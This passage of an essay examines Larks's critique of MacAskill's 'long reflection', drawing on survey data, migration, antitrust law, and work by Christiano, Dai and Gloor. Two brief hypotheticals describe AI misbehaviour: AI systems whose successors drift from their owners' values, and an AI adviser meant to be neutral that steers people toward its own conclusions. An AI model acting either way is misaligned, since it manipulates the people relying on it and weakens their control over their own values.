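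The Great Depression is a serious problem for this theory, because Friedman concedes that American society became more generous and democratic during the worst economic collapse in the country's history. The evidence covers only a handful of long episodes, so one exception this large matters. When a questioner pointed out that the Indian state of Gujarat had combined fast growth with intense hostility to Muslims, Friedman agreed that economics is only one of many factors. He also forecast that continued growth would bring the beginnings of political liberalisation to China "within our lifetimes". Chinese incomes have since risen several times over, without any such liberalisation so far.

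Friedman also has to decide what counts as moral progress. He treats the retreat from affirmative action as a symptom of decline, but someone who thinks affirmative action is unfair would not. The outcomes he considers concern how people treat one another, whereas Larks's claim is about how well they reason. These are connected, since tolerance helps free debate, but people could treat one another well and still reason badly.

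### What surveys show about zero-sum thinking

Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, tested part of the mechanism with much more data. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents in seven waves between October 2020 and July 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements about whether one side's gains come at another's expense, covering ethnic groups, citizens and non-citizens, trading partners, and income classes. People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, so the economists combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

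Respondents who scored higher were more likely to favour redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. These are all positions on who should get what, as Larks would expect. But Chinoy and colleagues suggest these people may sincerely want to correct a harm they believe one group is doing to another. The survey did not measure whether anyone argued dishonestly.

To test whether growth matters, the economists used the World Values Survey, which includes one question about zero-sum beliefs and covers many countries. Among 91,029 people, those who grew up during faster growth thought in less zero-sum terms, even after adjustments for age, sex, year of birth, and the country and wave of the survey (slope −0.372, standard error 0.099). Larks would predict this direction, and chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small. Growing up with no growth instead of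 2 per cent a year is associated with an increase in zero-sum beliefs of only about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the American survey, having an enslaved ancestor is associated with an increase of about 0.08 on a similar scale.

A permanent halt might have a larger effect than twenty slow years. The researchers found that Americans who grew up in counties with more slavery in 1860 still think in more zero-sum terms today, so such attitudes can last for generations and might build up. The anthropologist George Foster, whose work inspired the survey, found a similar outlook in rural Mexico in the 1960s. He called it the "image of limited good" and linked it to envy and to beliefs about witchcraft and the evil eye. This is close to what Larks fears, though peasant villages differ from a rich civilisation devoted to inquiry in many other ways.

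The survey's results on social mobility may support Larks less than they seem to, because they measure movement relative to other people, which can happen in a society with no growth. Respondents compared their household's income with that of other families, and did the same for their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents. For each step up the five-point scale from one generation to the next, the index of zero-sum thinking was about 0.02 lower, or a tenth of a standard deviation. But respondents whose families had fallen did not think in significantly more zero-sum terms. If that pattern reflects cause and effect, a society without growth in which many families changed places could have less zero-sum thinking than one in which every family stayed put.

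### Norms against deception

In a passage that Human Progress quotes, MacAskill says he wants a "morally exploratory world", with norms and institutions that improve people's moral views over time. He does not expect good ideas to win unaided. As one safeguard, he lists practices to discourage, including lying and brainwashing.

Larks thinks this list is much too short. Universities already condemn lying, and in Larks's view their problems come from subtler habits. Researchers rerun an analysis until they get the answer they want (p-hacking), or avoid a line of thought because colleagues might disapprove. Bad ideas can spread this way without anyone lying, and the same is true in the fight over resources, since people who argue for their own side usually believe what they say.

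Larks argues that if all of humanity spends centuries on philosophy, it should meet at least the standards that effective altruists set for themselves: welcoming dissent, interpreting opponents charitably, looking for flaws in their own plans, and caring more about finding the truth than about defending a position. MacAskill could accept all of these, so this complaint is a reason to add these standards to the long reflection rather than abandon it.

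It is harder to say whether such norms would hold for centuries without outside pressure. Psychology gives some reason to think they could. In 2015 a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies and got a statistically significant result in little more than a third of them. The failures support Larks's low opinion of academic incentives, but academics themselves exposed them, and some journals now agree to publish a study before anyone knows its results, which removes much of the motive for p-hacking. But moral philosophy has no equivalent of repeating an experiment, and journal policies can't stop people from avoiding unwelcome thoughts.

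## Whether migration or other mild competition could serve as a check

Larks credits war, commerce and scarcity with correcting bad ideas, and fears what would happen if a long reflection removed these pressures. But bad ideas can hurt the people who hold them even without war. For instance, people can move out of a badly run country or vote out its government. If mild competition of this kind did most of the correcting, a long reflection could keep it and do without the harsher kinds.

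Paul Christiano considered this possibility in his 2021 essay on decoupling deliberation from competition. He wants to protect people's thinking about values from competition, but he also calls competition an important "sanity-check" and finds the idea of getting rid of it scary.

### Leaving the competition to AI systems

Christiano uses "deliberation" to mean people working out what they want, learning from one another and settling their disagreements, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. Competition favours whatever views spread fastest or help people win, whereas he would prefer people to hold views they really believe. One way to achieve this is to pause competition until everyone has finished thinking, as a long reflection without growth would do, but Christiano thinks that is a lot to ask of rivals.

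Under decoupling, the rivals keep competing but don't let the results influence what they conclude. People can already do this to a limited extent by competing now and planning to think later, but years of competing will have changed them by then. AI systems that reliably did what their owners wanted would make it much easier. Each person would have such systems earn money and provide protection, and could take as long as necessary to think without losing anything to faster thinkers. Once people knew what they wanted, they would tell their AI systems how to use the wealth and influence built up in the meantime.

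This would deal with half of Larks's critique, since the economy could keep growing throughout, but it would make the other half worse. Under perfect decoupling, how well people think has no effect on the resources they end up with. Christiano imagines someone who never considers what her wealth is for, a community whose bad habits of argument lead it to insane conclusions, and a careless person who eventually builds a dangerous AI or drives himself mad. Without competitive discipline, others could only wait for them to correct themselves.

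Christiano still favours decoupling on balance, because competition is neither a robust safeguard nor the best possible one. Careful people could get some of its benefits by asking which of their choices would make them lose out in open competition, and whether they still stand by those choices. For example, a company that refuses to sell cigarettes to children will lose sales, but that is no reason to start selling to them. Christiano fears that most people aren't careful enough to do this unprompted, so he suggests keeping some safe kinds of competition, such as states competing to be great places to live, or restricting people's choices until they reach a reasonably high standard of competence.

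Decoupling may be hard to achieve. People have to talk to one another to think well, but talking also lets them manipulate one another. They could split up and think separately, but some might come back hostile. Christiano offers no clean solution. Another EA Forum writer doubts that AI systems could compete on equal terms while faithfully preserving their owners' values. Systems that allowed their successors somewhat different goals might expand faster. Competition would then keep shaping values whether or not anyone wanted it to, which would preserve some of the discipline Larks favors along with the pressures MacAskill fears.

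### Dai's challenge

Wei Dai challenged Christiano in the comments, asking whether human deliberation had got as far as it has only because of competition. In his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies wanted to avoid conquest or catch up with European living standards. He suggested that without such pressure, standards might drift as clothing fashions do, because people adopt beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are. Dai also wondered why people would bother to argue well once AI systems competed on their behalf, since so much thinking and talking now serves to win status, jobs and allies.

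Japan gives some support to both sides of this argument. In 1771 the physician Sugita Genpaku watched a dissection in Edo and saw that the organs matched the plates in a Dutch anatomy book, not the Chinese texts he had learned from. He and his colleagues began translating the book, though nobody had threatened them. Observation was enough to persuade these few scholars, but it took foreign rivals to make Japan adopt Western science on a large scale, which happened only after American warships arrived in 1853.

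Christiano thought the disagreement was over whether competition weeds out a few people who go wrong or keeps almost everyone from going wrong. He saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. He pointed out that many of the scenarios with a lot of backsliding involve violence or insecure property, and that his version of decoupling would protect people from both. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. He pointed instead to severe backsliding in the present. People in local policy debates were weighing arguments by the speaker's race and sex, and several people close to him had become certain that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen.

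These examples are also a problem for Dai's argument, because both come from one of the most competitive societies in the world. They show that standards of reasoning can slip despite elections, markets and military rivalry.

The two also guessed how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it was easily more than 50 per cent. Christiano guessed 10 per cent from easy failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent from hard ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the loss from easy failures but would do little about most of the hard ones.

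Even on Christiano's more optimistic numbers, competitive discipline could save about 5 per cent of the future's value, which is 5,000 times what he thinks humanity would lose by waiting 10,000 years. Larks therefore seems right to worry more about the quality of a long reflection than about the delay. However, Christiano attributes most of the loss from easy failures to people locking in a bad view before they have time to change their minds. A long reflection is meant to prevent lock-in, so this part of the risk should be smaller during one, provided the ban on irreversible steps holds.

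### Migration as evidence

MacAskill's main form of mild competition is fairly free migration between diverse societies, which is close to Christiano's suggestion about states. It would let people "vote with their feet", as Reason quotes MacAskill, but he claims only that their choices give some evidence of which society is better for them.

Larks agrees with much of this. Moving is expensive, so moving to a foreign country is a far more credible signal than merely praising it. The possibility that people will leave also restrains governments. Larks mentions the subjects of old empires who fled to the hills and the communist states that had to keep their people in at gunpoint.

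Departures helped change policy in China. In 1977 officials in Guangdong told Deng Xiaoping that large numbers of people were fleeing to Hong Kong, and he blamed the government's policies and said the army couldn't solve the problem. In 1980 the government made Shenzhen, just across the border from Hong Kong, a special economic zone open to foreign investment. Departures were only one of many reasons for the reforms, but they made the failure of the old policies visible. Dai fears that something like the Cultural Revolution could happen during a long reflection. China recovered from the Cultural Revolution partly because people could see a neighbouring society and try to reach it.

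It is less clear that migration can test moral views. People move mainly for higher wages, safety and to join relatives. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population of the United Arab Emirates, where they have almost no political rights, and few of them moved there because they approved of its political system. Migration also doesn't show how a society treats animals, future generations or anyone else who can't move there. A country that had abolished slavery at great expense might well lose free workers to a richer neighbour that had kept it.

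In a reflection without economic growth, migration would bring back some of the economic competition that MacAskill plays down, because richer societies would usually attract more people. Larks should welcome this effect.

### Societies that live off others

One of Larks's two objections is that migrants can't easily tell whether a pleasant society supports itself. It might be pleasant because it is good at begging or extorting resources from its neighbours. Larks imagines two societies, one with a high birth rate and one that is very slightly happier but has no children. People grow up in the first and move to the second. Anyone who counted migrants would judge the childless society better, although it couldn't exist without the other one.

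The logic is sound, and Monaco is a milder case. It has charged its residents no income tax for over 150 years, which attracts rich people whose fortunes depend on workers, schools and courts in countries that do tax income. If every country copied Monaco, they would have to fund schools some other way.

But a society can depend on newcomers without being parasitic. In the early eighteenth century London buried more people than it baptised, and it grew only because of migration from the countryside. It also supplied the countryside with goods and credit and bought its crops. People couldn't distinguish London from Larks's childless society just by counting migrants. They would also need to know what each society gives its neighbours in return, and whether it would still work if the others imitated it. The long reflection would set aside centuries for moral inquiry, so people should be able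 to study both questions.

A society without children is also vulnerable in the long run. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, relied on converts and adopted orphans for new members. They numbered several thousand in the mid-nineteenth century, but both sources dwindled, and only a handful of Shakers are left. Larks's childless society would likewise shrink once it had drawn too many people away from the society that raised them. This correction might take generations, and until then migration figures would misleadingly favor the childless society, but a long reflection would last long enough for it to happen.

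### Population limits

Larks's other objection is that MacAskill's possible limit on the population of any one country could stop migration from showing where people want to live. The limit is meant to contain countries' military strength, and immigration adds to that strength by adding to the population. Larks thinks the United States and close allies such as Britain and Canada could perhaps conquer the world already, so if a long reflection began tomorrow, the United States might have to stop all immigration and perhaps deport people. Nobody would then be moving there, however attractive the country was.

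Larks's example of the American border doesn't quite fit MacAskill's tentative suggestion, which concerned population. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, while India and China have about 17 per cent each, so a limit on population would affect those two long before it affected America. Only a limit on power as a whole would close the American border. Larks could reply, correctly, that a population limit would be pointless if it ignored the strongest country, but that is an argument against using population to measure the danger.

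Even a closed border would leave some evidence of people's preferences, because a full country could keep a waiting list. The American visa lottery attracts millions of entries a year for at most 55,000 visas. Entering takes so little money or effort that it is weak evidence of wanting to move, but joining a list that required a large deposit or years of language study would be much better evidence. If residents could sell their places, the price would show how badly outsiders wanted to come, though it would give rich people more say.

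We could also still see people leaving the worst societies, even if they couldn't get into the best. Suppose that a world of ten billion people allowed no country more than 500 million. If the three most popular countries were full, they would hold at most 15 per cent of humanity, and everyone else could still move among the others.

A waiting list would show which countries people prefer, but it would put little pressure on the unpopular ones. If ten million people want to leave a country and can't get in anywhere better, that country keeps their labour and taxes. The popular country can't grow, so its way of life gains influence only if others choose to copy it. Larks wants bad ideas to lose influence even when the people who hold them refuse to learn, and that would happen only if people actually moved.

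Larks also mentions practical dangers. If people expected a country to fill up, they might all rush to get in first, as depositors do in a bank run. And if births rather than immigrants pushed a country over its limit, the government might enforce the limit with atrocities, as happened under China's one-child policy. Under that policy, which lasted from around 1980 to 2015, officials forced many women to have abortions or be sterilised.

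### The comparison with monopolies

MacAskill compares population limits to antitrust regulations, which he says prevent any single company from dominating a market. Larks objects that antitrust law doesn't forbid monopoly itself, only certain unfair ways of gaining or using it.

Larks is right about both US and EU law. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that a company with monopoly power breaks the law only if it also acts to exclude competitors. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits abusing a dominant position, not holding one. Larks argues by analogy that a country should be free to grow through births and voluntary immigration, but not through something like slavery.

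Larks leaves out merger rules, which fit MacAskill's purpose better. American and European authorities can block a merger that would seriously harm competition, even if neither company has done anything wrong. The equivalent for countries would be a limit on annexations, political unions and perhaps close alliances. Such a limit would leave individuals free to move.

Another possible remedy is to divide a country that has become too powerful. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the break-up of Standard Oil as proof that democracies can deal with excessive market power. That case also supports Larks's reading of the law, because the Supreme Court ordered the break-up in 1911 only after finding that the company had acted illegally. A divided country could still accept immigrants, but persuading a great power to divide itself would be far harder than breaking up an oil company.

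MacAskill's comparison fits the purpose of antitrust law better than it fits the rules. Ferguson (2025), then chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, recalled that Senator John Sherman, who wrote the first American antitrust statute, had likened monopolists to kings. There is also good reason to treat countries more strictly than companies, because a country that conquers the world may end the competition for good, while a company that wins a market can still lose it to a newcomer.

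### Elections and open argument

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, would rather keep the competition that liberal societies already have. They think markets and democracy should govern even the far future. Like Larks, they worry that a long reflection would have to suppress growth. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in 200 years, so people who wanted 200 years to prepare for changes on that scale would have to hold back growth during that time.

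Elections are one of the mild checks they defend. Voters who notice that things are going badly can remove the people in charge without bloodshed, even if they don't know which policy is best. This works well against famine or corruption, but it would work less well against a mistake about what is ultimately valuable, because voters in a rich and peaceful society might never feel any harm from it.

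Persuasion can also be a form of competition. MacAskill has worried that people might avoid learning inconvenient moral truths. Goldstein and Salib reply that this avoidance can last only if it doesn't put the people who do it at a competitive disadvantage. Someone who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without followers, while someone who wants converts has to talk to people, who may end up converting him. Over time this should favour better views, provided that open discussion tends to spread true ideas rather than merely catchy ones. Larks doubts that it does. Goldstein and Salib state this condition but don't show that it holds, so anyone who shares Larks's doubt will be unconvinced.

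### Gloor on reflection without urgent causes

Larks's post didn't start a large debate. The EA Forum Wiki lists it with 43 points from readers' votes and two comments, compared with 73 points and 29 comments for the forum's discussion of Hanson's criticism. Aldred includes Larks's post among four criticisms in his *Long Reflection Reading List*. Muehlhauser, who shares the worry, told Larks in 2023 that he would have discussed the post in his own essay if he had written the essay more recently.

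Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics on the forum, said in one of the two comments that the post gave good examples of points he had wanted to make himself. He added another way a long reflection might change people's values. He thinks people often become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. During a long reflection, others would already have dealt with the worst problems or put them on hold, and people without morally urgent causes might form different values from those who grew up with them. Gloor considers this neither good nor bad in itself, which makes his point more neutral than Larks's. Migration would not address this change in values, since every society would be equally safe.

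Gloor had explored such effects in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on what he calls reflection procedures. A reflection procedure consists of an environment (the resources available to someone thinking about values) and a strategy for using it. In his favourite example, a person stays at a comfortable retreat with a superintelligent AI adviser and can run experiments in virtual reality, such as testing what a copy of their younger self would have believed if it had read different philosophers first.

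Even this ideal arrangement requires many judgment calls, such as which arguments to hear first, whether to bring friends (whose approval may influence the outcome), and whether to allow competition. Gloor thinks that without competition people might reason more purely, but might also adopt extreme values that they could never live by in ordinary life. Larks expects competition to expose false beliefs, while Gloor thinks it may keep people's values connected to what motivates them.

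Gloor also lists pitfalls that people could avoid in theory but perhaps not in practice:

- The strangeness of the process could cause a breakdown, or make someone fix on a set of values just to be done with it.
- Pleasures in virtual reality could be so addictive that people forgot why they had come.
- Some arguments might persuade by exploiting quirks of human psychology.
- An AI adviser meant to be neutral might push people towards its own conclusions.
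- Outsiders might try to manipulate the result.

Most of these could affect a whole society as well as one person at a retreat. As a partial test, Gloor suggests checking whether the same person reaches the same values when the procedure is rerun with small changes. If not, either the procedure is unreliable in some way or the person has no single set of values to discover. A world of many separate societies could run a similar test on a large scale, and agreement between societies that had reasoned independently would be impressive. Free migration would weaken this test, because people take their ideas with them when they move. Anyone designing a long reflection would have to decide how much independence between societies to give up for the evidence and discipline that migration provides.
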